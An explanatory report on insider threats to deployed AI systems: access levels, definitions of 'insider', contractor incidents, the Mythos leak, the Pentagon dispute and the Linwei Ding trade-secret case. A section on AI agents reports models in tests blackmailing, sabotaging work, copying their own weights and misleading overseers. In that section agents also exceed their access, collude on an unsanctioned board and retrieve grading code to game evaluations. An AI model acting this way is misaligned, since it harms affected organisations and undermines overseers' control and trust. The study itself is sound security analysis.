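# Insiders, malicious users and self-learning in the security of deployed AI systems

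## Who can reach a deployed AI system, and what there is to protect

Securing deployed AI systems means protecting systems that people already use against theft, tampering and harmful use. The field began as a branch of computer security. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on interviews and a workshop with specialists, reports that early researchers mostly studied how to fool a narrow program, such as one that recognises images, or how to corrupt the data it learned from. Language models widened the field, which now includes protecting the models themselves, which represent billions of dollars of research, and containing AI agents that act on their own.

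Much of the danger comes from people who have been given access. Insiders are people an organisation has trusted with access to, or knowledge of, what it values, and most of them mean no harm. Malicious users use the ordinary product for harmful purposes. Self-learning, in which a system's behaviour changes through its experience in use, can cause problems without any attacker, because the system people use may differ from the one its makers tested.

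### The parts of a system, and how they come together

Someone who types a question into a chatbot uses several separate things at once. The central one is the model, which consists of weights. These are numbers learned in training, each attached to a connection in a neural network. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* describes the weights of Claude, the model made by the company Anthropic, as a terabyte-sized file. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. That is why RAND, an American policy research organisation, called the weights an AI company's "crown jewels" in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024).

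The operator, the company that offers the product, adds other parts around the weights. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before any user's message. Safeguards include classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Tools let the model search the web, run code or send email. Stored memory keeps notes between sessions, and logs record who asked for what. The system also depends on the training pipeline, which consists of the data, code and automatic graders that produced the current weights and will produce the next ones.

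The same model can be deployed with different safeguards and for different users. Anthropic's 2026 system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as one model in two configurations. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners may use it. Because the weights are the same, a Fable 5 customer who got around the safeguards would have access to much of the capability that the partners have.

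A system's memory can also need protection. When Anthropic had Fable 5 play the card game Slay the Spire, letting it keep notes in files improved its play three times more than it had improved an earlier model's. Anyone able to edit such notes could change what the system does without changing its weights.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with a valuable asset, the techniques and design know-how that make models better. This knowledge is spread across source code, documents, messages and people's heads rather than kept in a file of its own, and a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it.

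Engineers usually save checkpoints during training, which are copies of the weights at one moment, then choose one and freeze it so that its weights stop changing. Testers then probe it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, the operator adds the prompt and safeguards, and the company releases the result. The test results hold for that checkpoint under the conditions in which it was tested.

A developer's staff can use a model before its public release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, was available inside the company from 24 February 2026 and that the public announcement came on 7 April. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch. Models in internal use also keep changing. Developers run short-lived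 variants, including some "helpful-only" versions without the usual safety filters, and the paper warns that small changes can add up to a system notably riskier than the one assessed.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Confidentiality is one of three properties that security engineers traditionally look for in a system. It means that only people with permission can read secret information. For an AI company, the most serious breach of confidentiality is an unauthorized person getting a copy of a model's weights, because the developer cannot get the copy back. Whoever has it can train away the safety measures and run the model without classifiers or logging.

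Integrity means that nobody has secretly or improperly altered the system. An insider might slip corrupted examples into the next model's training data, in which case nothing goes missing and the model may still pass its tests. Delaney and colleagues add that such sabotage can compound, because current models help produce the training data and graders for later ones.

Availability means that people who are entitled to use the system can do so when they need it. An attacker might disrupt access by flooding a service with requests, but access can also be lost without an attack. *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page by the software vendor Bike4Mind, records that customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 after a US government export-control directive. Businesses that had built products on either model had to do without it for a time.

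Misuse does not fit well into the scheme of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A customer can get a model's help with a cyberattack without reading any secrets, altering the model or disrupting the service for others. AI companies therefore treat misuse as a separate problem. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a standard meant to make the models harder to use for catastrophic harm and to protect their weights from theft.

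### The range of access

People have many different degrees of access to a deployed AI system, from a stranger with a web browser to an engineer at the training cluster. Companies differ in the details, but the usual pattern is as follows.

| Who | What they can read | What they can change | What they can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous user | The system's answers | The current conversation | Name and purpose, though the operator may keep the text |
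| Paying customer | Answers in large volume | Their own system prompt, tools and stored memory | A harmful project, split into innocent-looking requests or spread over several accounts |
| Customer who can fine-tune | The same, plus the behaviour of their altered model | The weights of their own version, indirectly, through the examples they supply | A few bad examples among thousands of good ones |
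| Vendor or contractor | Whatever the job calls for, sometimes unreleased models | Ratings and examples that feed into training | Harmful requests, where the job consists of making them |
| Ordinary employee | Internal models, documents, often much of the code | Code, usually after a colleague's review | Misuse in the middle of a normal day's work |
| Engineer with access to weights or training code | Checkpoints, training data, safeguards | The model itself | A harmful edit among many legitimate ones, and perhaps the log of it |
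| Executive | Nearly anything they ask for | The rules, and who has access | An improper order that looks like a business decision |
| Cloud host | Data on its machines, unless hardware protections prevent it | The hardware and software underneath the system | Copying at a level the developer's own logs do not reach |

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data, and it is the first point at which an outsider can change the model's weights. The customer normally never sees the weights, because the provider stores them and runs the training. The provider can also inspect the training examples.

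Contractors rank well below a developer's own staff in this order, but they can have more freedom than paying customers. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in the safeguards on the platforms that people outside the company use to rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the figures. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on those platforms. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, many with weak screening. The cause was a flag, intended only for internal use, that switched off both the blocking and the logging. These contractors were therefore less restricted than any paying customer in seeking help with biological weapons, and they left less of a record.

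In a second incident on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software call a model directly, and used models outside their assigned work. For roughly two weeks, the models they could access included Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip, after this kind of access had been possible for several weeks, and contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors took no model weights or customer data.

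The important distinction among a company's insiders is whether they can access the machines that hold the model weights. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy that used only this test to separate "basic" from "sophisticated" insider risk. Insiders counted as sophisticated if they had lasting access to systems that process weights or could request temporary access. Because the definition depends on access rather than skill, it classes a careless engineer with such access as a sophisticated risk and a trained spy in the sales department as a basic one. The policy promised robust controls only against basic insider risk.

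On a plain reading, the same test also covers some employees of the cloud host, who service machines that process weights but do not work for the developer. One technical answer is confidential computing, in which special hardware protects weights, code and data even while the machine is using them. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked it fourth in importance among all the priorities they scored, which suggests that there is demand for it and that they did not consider the work finished.

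Executives are hard to constrain for a different reason: the people who would enforce a rule against them work for them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's 2026 policy, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the policy recommends that the industry protect itself against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

### Why access does not reveal intent

Delaney and colleagues sort the evidence about insiders under means, motive and opportunity. Access provides the opportunity and a powerful model provides some of the means, but neither provides a motive. Nearly all the people who can copy the weights will therefore never do the great damage they could. An employee with a clean record at hiring can still become a threat later. The ways to steal weights that RAND catalogues include placing a candidate in a job, but also bribery and extortion, which let an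 outsider exploit an honest employee's access.

An intruder usually has to do something that no employee does, such as guessing a password or running foreign code, and defenders can watch for it. An engineer who copies a checkpoint to sell it may type the same command at the same desk as the day before, when the copy was for a test, so defenders can't tell from the log why the checkpoint was copied.

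Anthropic ran into this when it reviewed the unfiltered contractor traffic. It had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people had sent and flag harmful biological content. According to The Next Web, the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker to find weaknesses. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

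That is reassuring about the 62, but much less so about the red-teamers, because about 378 flagged transcripts were theirs and staff read only a sample. The software could detect dangerous questions but not whether the person asking was acting in good faith, so someone who wanted forbidden answers could have sought them by taking a red-teaming job. Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have been hired in such a role.

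Anthropic checks internal use of its models after the fact, but this monitoring does not yet cover all employees or all usage on sensitive computing clusters, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on the company's document.

### When the strongest models stay inside

Insiders matter more when a company keeps its best model internal. The Axios report *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the stronger models can be safely released. Some people at the companies and in the wider research community are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson responded that "Keeping a model internal doesn't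 make it safe." An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases.

The sources worried mainly about models that escape control or deceive the people watching them, but Anthropic's answer also applies to insiders. Withholding a model from release shuts out malicious customers while leaving employees, contractors and cloud staff with access to something nobody outside has. Delaney and colleagues suggest measuring the danger by comparing the internal model with what is already public. A rogue employee, or anyone willing to bribe one, gains little if the public model is nearly as good, and more as the gap widens. Internal models also get less outside scrutiny, and some run without safety filters. However, Delaney and colleagues judge that outside hackers would find an internal model's weights no easier to steal than a public model's, and possibly harder.

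Accounts of the size of the gap vary by source and date. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release and described as only somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) adds that researchers were using Model 2 heavily to write software and automate engineering work. The model had not gone through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests. Three months later, the sources in the Axios report described a much larger gap but gave no measurements.

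Companies can also hold a model back from their own staff. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a 30 November essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said the company had delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model and limited its use while it strengthened monitoring and controls. Anthropic had also given outside evaluators, including the testing group METR, "employee-like access" to its models. This access should help with the lack of scrutiny, but it also adds a few more insiders.

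## What makes someone an insider

Security specialists would disagree about whether an outside evaluator with employee-like access to a model is an insider. Some reserve the word for people who abuse their access, while others apply it to everyone who has access, honest or not. The choice of definition affects whom a company watches and whether a supplier or a piece of software can be an insider.

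### Four definitions

Until 2023, the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises organisations on guarding against threats such as espionage and terrorism, used the narrow sense. NPSA (2023) gives the older definition as "a person who exploits, or has the intention to exploit, their legitimate access" for purposes the organisation has not approved. Intention alone was enough to meet this definition, but a person with no bad purpose could not meet it.

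Since May 2023 NPSA has used "insider" in the broad sense, for anyone who "has, or previously had, authorised access to or knowledge of" an organisation's resources, including its people, processes, data and buildings. It uses "insider threat" for an insider who "either intends to or is likely to cause harm or loss". Because of the word "likely", the second term also covers people who mean well, such as an engineer who keeps ignoring security updates. NPSA explained that much harm comes from unintentional acts, and that people had been using one word for both the whole workforce and its few dangerous members.

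The American definitions are also broad. The US government's *National Insider Threat Policy* defines an insider as "Any person with authorized access to any United States Government resource", and an insider threat as the danger that such a person will use the access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm national security. The government set up its National Insider Threat Task Force after WikiLeaks released thousands of classified documents. The task force's fact sheet describes someone who "misuses or betrays, wittingly or unwittingly," their access. The task force uses "unwittingly" to cover an employee whom an adversary tricks into serving its aims.

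Read literally, the American policy covers only people who currently have access, so it excludes someone who resigned last month and remembers a secret design. The British definition includes such people, as does *Defining Insider Threats*, a guidance page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). This difference is serious for AI companies because so much of their valuable know-how is in people's memories.

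Paul Martin, who headed the British authority under its earlier name, still prefers the narrow sense. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines an insider as "a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways". An organisation trusts people by giving them access to things it values, and an insider betrays that trust by exploiting the access or intending to. Martin and Mercer observe that everyone is an insider under the new British wording.

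The table applies the four definitions to some cases at an AI company, reading the American one as if it covered company property.

| Case | UK until 2023 | UK since 2023 | US policy | Betrayal of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest engineer with access to the weights | No | Insider | Insider | No |
| Engineer who plans to copy the weights but hasn't started | Insider | Insider and threat | Insider and threat | Insider |
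| Employee who copies them under blackmail | Insider | Insider and threat | Insider and threat | Insider |
| Employee who emails secret code to the wrong address | No | Insider, and a threat if likely to do harm | Insider and threat | Unclear |
| Former employee who sells remembered designs | Unclear, since the access has ended | Insider and threat | No | Insider |
| AI agent that leaks files | No | No | No | Insider, if "entity" replaces "person" |

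Martin and Mercer don't make clear whether a careless employee is an insider. Their definition seems to exclude the employee, because nobody exploits access by accident. But they also describe insiders' intentions as ranging from deliberate to unwitting, which would include the employee.

The broad sense is easier to use because a company can list everyone with access to its weights today, but not everyone who means to steal them. However, the list doesn't show which of those people deserve attention. The change also affects statistics, because the British authority's research on insider cases from 2009 and 2013 used the narrow definition, and its figures are not comparable with counts that include accidents.

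A broad definition of "threat" has the drawback of grouping very different acts together. The Federation of American Scientists' *Insider Threat Policy Equates Leakers, Spies, Terrorists* makes this objection to the American policy. At an AI company, the same label could cover both an engineer who sells a model to a foreign government and one who tells a journalist that the model is unsafe. The American policy tells agencies to respect whistleblower protections, but it still classes unauthorised disclosure with espionage.

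### Malicious, recruited and careless insiders

CISA describes malicious insiders as people who seek personal gain or act on a grievance, and says many want to "get even" after a missed promotion or a dismissal. However, Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) found signs of disgruntlement in only 51 of the roughly 1,100 malicious insiders in its collection (4.6%). Outsiders had recruited or induced 157 of the insiders (14.0%), and 238 (21.3%) had worked with at least one outsider.

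Case files probably miss many private grudges, so the 4.6% may be too low. The collection also includes only people who were caught. Martin and Mercer warn that the best insiders may never be discovered, and they believe the most dangerous are those recruited and directed by a capable outsider. They add that most known insiders turned harmful after joining.

CISA treats working with an outsider as a subset of malicious behaviour, but an engineer who copies model weights because someone is threatening their family has neither of the motives it lists, even though the act is deliberate. Martin and Mercer handle this case better by asking separately how deliberate the act is and how far an outsider controls it. The engineer scores high on both, a thief working alone scores high only on deliberateness, and an employee fooled by a spy scores high only on outside control.

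The distinction matters because different insiders need different treatment. The threat of prison may deter a thief acting alone, but an engineer who is being blackmailed already faces a worse threat and needs a safe way to report it. The National Insider Threat Task Force similarly stresses that a person who looks dangerous may have no malicious intent and need help, and that stepping in early can save that person's career as well as protect secrets.

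CISA divides carelessness by insiders into negligence, where people know a rule and ignore it, and accidents, such as mistyping an email address. The academic overview *Malicious Insider Threats* suggests reducing honest mistakes through better training and procedures, and reducing negligence by trying to make workers more engaged.

Real cases can be harder to classify. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) reports that CISA's acting director uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT under a temporary exception from the Department of Homeland Security. Since the department had allowed the use of the tool, it may be unfair to call the director "negligent", and "accidental" is plainly wrong.

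Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust, quoted in SecureWorld, adds the compromised insider, whose credentials an outsider has stolen. The organisation never trusted the outsider, who now has the insider's access and looks the same as the insider in the computer's records.

### The contractor and the Mythos model

A case from April 2026 involves all of these distinctions. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it to selected organisations for defensive security work. That same day, a small group in a private Discord channel about unreleased AI models began using it, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). One member reportedly worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized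 access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group found where the model was running by combining this person's credentials with information from an earlier data breach at another company, the AI training startup Mercor.

Anthropic confirmed much less, saying that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems. By 28 April it had reported revoking the access, according to Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre. The contractor employee's role and the number of people involved (three, according to the bulletin) come from press reports.

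The group's behaviour does too. Its members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that they had the model but little evidence of what else they did with it. They reportedly described themselves as curious and kept away from hacking tasks, but according to SiliconANGLE they did so to avoid detection.

This may be the same event as the contractor incident in Anthropic's August risk report, although the two accounts differ on how the contractors got in.

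Under the broad definitions, the contractor's employee is an insider regardless of intent. CISA lists contractors and vendors among its examples, and the American policy also covers subcontractors. Under the narrow definitions, whether the employee is an insider depends on what they knew. Using a legitimate login to help friends reach a forbidden model exploits access and betrays trust. If the friends used the login without the employee's knowledge, the employee did neither, and only the word "unwittingly" in the American definition covers the case. The employee reportedly belonged to the group, which makes ignorance less likely, but the public accounts don't establish what the employee knew.

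The rest of the group were outsiders, though the new British definition excludes them only if it is read sympathetically. It covers "authorised access to or knowledge of" an organisation's resources. If "authorised" applies only to the access, anyone who learned something from the leaked Mercor data became an insider. Presumably the authority means knowledge that the organisation entrusted to someone.

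The case also shows how quickly the number of insiders can grow. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, said that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen". His estimate is plausible, since each partner brings its own staff and perhaps contractors, most of whom Anthropic will never meet. His further conclusion that China must already have obtained the model doesn't follow, because the group had a contractor's login, which a foreign intelligence service might lack.

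### The supplier who can change the model

A customer that depends on an AI model has to trust the company that makes it. Even without entering the customer's offices or reading its files, the supplier can release an update that changes how the model behaves. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic made this possibility a legal question.

The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) recounts that the government refused any restrictions and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In court, the government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security danger. Anthropic challenged the designation as punishment for its speech. Its case also relied partly on the claim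 that it keeps strict control over its most capable models, so The Next Web thought the Mythos leak was badly timed for the company.

The courts have disagreed. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument about Anthropic's influence over its models. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

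A supplier fits the broad definitions of an insider fairly well. The American policy's definition of "employee" includes "an industrial or commercial contractor", which can be a company as well as a person. But meeting these definitions does not make a supplier a threat, and the government needed to show that it was one. The government's argument from the supplier's ability would apply equally to every company that updates its customers' models. Even a rival that accepted all of the Pentagon's terms could add a hidden behaviour to its next release.

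Anthropic, by contrast, had told its customer, the Pentagon, which uses it objected to. The Pentagon could reasonably worry that a supplier might withhold or limit its product in a war, but that is a worry about availability, which an ordinary contract dispute can also raise. By Martin and Mercer's standard, a supplier that states its objections openly has not betrayed anyone. Betrayal would require something like a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the supplier could trigger later.

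Parts of the government seem to have trusted the company more than the designation implies. The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, already had access to Mythos in April, according to reports that SiliconANGLE cites.

How much a supplier can change depends on how the system is installed. The supplier has few chances to interfere after delivery if the customer runs a frozen copy of the model on its own machines and tests each update before accepting it. But a supplier that runs the model itself, with the customer connecting over the internet, can replace the model quickly.

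### AI agents with credentials

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by using software tools, often with its own login. Most official definitions of an insider exclude agents because they refer to a "person". CISA revised its main insider threat guide on 9 September 2026, and the new material on AI dealt with its use to manipulate or deceive, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. Some security professionals would include agents. Rex Booth, security chief at the identity company SailPoint, told SecureWorld that machine accounts and AI agents now count as insiders.

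*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest argument for this view. It comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive and harmful behaviour. The paper draws two conditions from the American definitions. An insider has authorised access and takes actions that can damage national security, whether on purpose or not. Because unintended harm counts, the paper doesn't have to show that a model can intend anything.

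Their second premise is that models already have the access. The Pentagon now runs models on its classified networks, and its generative AI platform, GenAI.mil, has more than 1.3 million users. Staff can use the platform to build agents that work with some of the department's most sensitive unclassified data. Such models may also learn a lot about an agency's defences and weaknesses, much as a long-serving employee does.

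The third premise is that models can do the kinds of damage that human insiders do. In tests, models have disclosed information without permission, attempted blackmail, sabotaged work, tried to copy their own weights elsewhere, sought forbidden access and misled their overseers. Models also make ordinary mistakes that can leak secrets, as a person might by sending an email to the wrong address. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that the risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human staff, and that government programmes written for people do not fully cover it.

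The argument depends mainly on its first premise, which is too broad. A faulty backup program with an administrator's password also has authorised access and can destroy data by accident, yet hardly anyone would call it an insider. An agent differs from such a program because it chooses its own steps towards a goal and may choose ones that its operator would have forbidden. The case for treating agents as insiders therefore depends on how often they do this outside laboratory tests, and Pistillo and colleagues accept that bad behaviour in a contrived test need not carry over to real use.

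Better evidence came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) dates OpenAI's first disclosure to 21 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

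The agents were outsiders to Hugging Face, which had never given them access. The incident at OpenAI is a better example of insiders. On 19 July, according to a company statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI had given the agents a task and somewhere to run, and they extended that access to systems it had not opened to them. Martin and Mercer describe the same pattern in people, who typically acquire more access than their jobs require.

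Intent is much harder to establish. Martin and Mercer argue that language models neither know nor care whether what they produce is true, and that apparent scheming can come from ambiguous instructions or patterns in the training data. But Pistillo and colleagues list "intentional lying" among the behaviours researchers have observed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how difficult the question can be in practice. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. Alspach reports that one model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded. The damage to those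 systems is the same whether or not the model knew they were real. A person in that position might say they had been deceived, and an investigator would ask when they began to suspect the truth, but there is no agreed way to ask a model that question.

The comparison with human staff is weakest on preventing harm. Companies rely on employees' fear of punishment and their loyalty to colleagues and employer. Martin and Mercer see a role for deterrence only against outsiders who might try to manipulate an AI system, and they doubt that anyone could hold the system itself accountable. After the July break-in, California sued OpenAI (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026), and none of the agents could be prosecuted as an employee could.

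Firing an engineer removes that person's judgement and habits from the company, but shutting down an agent may leave thousands of others running on the same weights, with the same tendency to misbehave. Those copies may also be poor supervisors of one another. Only 11.5% of the malicious insiders in the Carnegie Mellon University collection had colluded with another insider, so requiring a second employee's approval is a useful safeguard among people. Martin and Mercer propose that models from different vendors should check each other's work, which would at least avoid relying on a model to catch its own copy.

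Agents have one security advantage over people. Before giving a model a password, a company can put it through the same temptation a thousand times with small variations, which it can't do with a job applicant. Pistillo and colleagues recommend running such tests in the setting where the model will work, followed by constant monitoring and by controls that hold even if the model evades both the tests and the monitoring.

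## Insiders who steal models and knowledge

An insider at an AI company can steal its model weights, its knowledge of how to build models, or its plans and private conversations. These differ in what a thief can do with them, and even more in how easily one person can take them.

### What a thief gains

A copy of the weights is a finished product, so a thief can profit from it without doing any research, as RAND's report on algorithmic insights points out. But the copy stays as it was when it was stolen, while the developer moves on to the next model. The weights also reveal some of the techniques used to make them.

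RAND uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the know-how behind better models. Some insights concern training, such as a new network design or a better way of cleaning data. Others improve a model after its main training, or make a finished model faster and cheaper to run. The definition excludes weights, raw data and anything already public.

Such knowledge is valuable because it substitutes for computing power. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. On that trend, a company whose methods are two years out of date has missed three halvings and needs about eight times as much computing power as a rival with current methods.

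RAND illustrates how stealing a method differs from stealing weights with the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it further. Someone who stole this method before it was published would have had no model to run, but they could have used it to improve every language model they trained afterward. Stolen weights would have given them only one model.

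Stolen knowledge, such as a training recipe, is of little use without chips, data and skilled engineers, so a thief who lacks them would have to sell it to somebody better equipped. RAND uses the Chinese company DeepSeek to show how far good techniques can go. DeepSeek matched leading American models on several tests with roughly a tenth of the computing power, and reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of one model. But it also needed a large stock of hardware, on which analysts estimate it spent well over $500 million in total.

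RAND's definition does not cover plans and conversations. A rival who eavesdrops on executives can learn what a company will release and when, what it will charge, and which deals it is negotiating. Much of that goes out of date within months. Meetings can also reveal who has access to the weights and what worries the security team, which may stay useful for longer to someone planning another theft. A recording of researchers explaining a new technique to their managers captures the technique too.

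### Why knowledge is harder to guard

Suppose a company limits an employee's computer to sending 10 megabits per second out of its network. A terabyte of model weights is 8 trillion bits, so sending it would take 800,000 seconds, or a little over nine days. Two thousand pages of plain text, at about 3,000 characters a page, come to 6 megabytes, or 48 million bits, and would take about five seconds.

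| What the thief sends | Size | Time at 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| A model's weights | 1 terabyte | 9.3 days |
| The same weights, compressed to a quarter of the size | 250 gigabytes | 2.3 days |
| One hour of recorded speech | About 14 megabytes | 12 seconds |
| 2,000 pages of plain text | 6 megabytes | 5 seconds |

The security team therefore has days to notice someone sending out the weights, which is the reason for limiting outgoing data, but almost no time to notice someone sending documents. Even for weights, the limit helps only if the network is the only way they can leave. An employee who could plug in a portable drive that writes a gigabyte a second could copy the whole terabyte in about 17 minutes.

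Insiders can also leak knowledge by talking, without using a computer. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, or about 15 characters a second. At that rate, reading a terabyte aloud would take more than 2,000 years, but explaining an idea in 500 words takes less than four minutes.

Ideas that can be explained in four minutes are sometimes the most valuable. RAND found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. Its example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The mechanism is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A large engineering system is harder to steal because nobody can memorise tens of thousands of lines of code.

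Many people also need the knowledge to do their jobs. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but engineers have to know a training method to use it. The same method may exist in several forms, so a thief can copy the code, photograph an internal document or persuade one of the people who developed the method to describe it. Restricting access to the code doesn't prevent the other two kinds of theft.

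RAND lists 44 ways of acquiring insights, most of them taken from its earlier work on model weights. It adds six that matter specifically for insights, including looking over someone's shoulder, drawing secrets out of people in conversation, and getting them from former employees. Experts judged that even an amateur with a few days and $1,000 could exploit some of the 44, including exposed passwords and former employees. They worried most about methods that work through people. Only 20 specialists gave these ratings, and they were estimating what attackers could do, not counting thefts, so the ratings are better evidence of what professionals fear than of what happens most often.

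The RAND report ranks insiders with criminal syndicates, in the middle of a five-step scale of attackers. An insider has far less money and skill than a syndicate but starts with access, and RAND judges that defending against either takes a comparable investment. The report's main remedy is to divide knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the two highest levels of protection, this means isolated facilities and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, which would change how a company works. RAND expects protecting knowledge to conflict with productivity more than protecting weights does.

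### Linwei Ding and Google's data centres

The fullest public record of an insider taking AI knowledge comes from the prosecution of Linwei Ding, whom Google hired in 2019 to write software for its AI supercomputing centres. His job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware and the programs that run on it. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* summarises the 2024 indictment, which alleges that he secretly uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023.

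Prosecutors said at trial that Ding had copied thousands of internal documents, 105 of which contained trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The documents described how Google designs, builds and organises specialised chips into supercomputers that train large language models. The indictment also covered the software that assigns work to those chips. The case was about the means of building and running models, not the weights of any model.

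On his work laptop, Ding copied material from Google's source files into Apple Notes, converted the notes into PDF files and uploaded them. The indictment says this evaded the software Google used to stop confidential data from leaving. Presumably the software was better at recognising Google's own files than the same text in a new format. The pace would not have drawn attention either, since 500 files over that period is about ten a week.

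In June 2022, the head of a young Chinese technology company emailed Ding about an offer to become its chief technology officer. Ding was in China from late October 2022 until late March 2023, and met investors there while still employed by Google. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company. In one document, the company mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and told investors that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

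In November 2023, about 18 months after the first upload and more than six months after the last one in the indictment, Ding presented his company at an investor conference in Beijing. Google discovered the uploads through that presentation and locked him out of its network. In December 2023 another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it seem that he was at work in the United States while he was in China. Bloomberg Government identifies that employee as one of his former interns. Prosecutors said that Ding had lied to an investigator about having Google documents on his personal computer.

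Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets because Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect them, as the law requires. They said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the files, and that Google labelled its confidential material inconsistently. They also argued that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. RAND describes how knowledge becomes harder to keep secret as more people need it. Such wide access may also make it harder to persuade a court that the knowledge was a trade secret.

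The jury deliberated for three hours on 29 January 2026 and convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Prosecutors had added the espionage counts in February 2025, claiming that he had applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Chinese government.

Each theft count carried up to 10 years in prison and each espionage count up to 15. On 1 September 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less a day, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Prosecutors had described the theft as undercutting a decade of Google's work. Someone considering a similar theft might think the sentence light, though Ding also lost his job and now has a criminal record.

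### The recording device at OpenAI

In a case now before the same federal court, Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. The charge carries up to five years in prison. No jury has heard the evidence, and he is presumed innocent.

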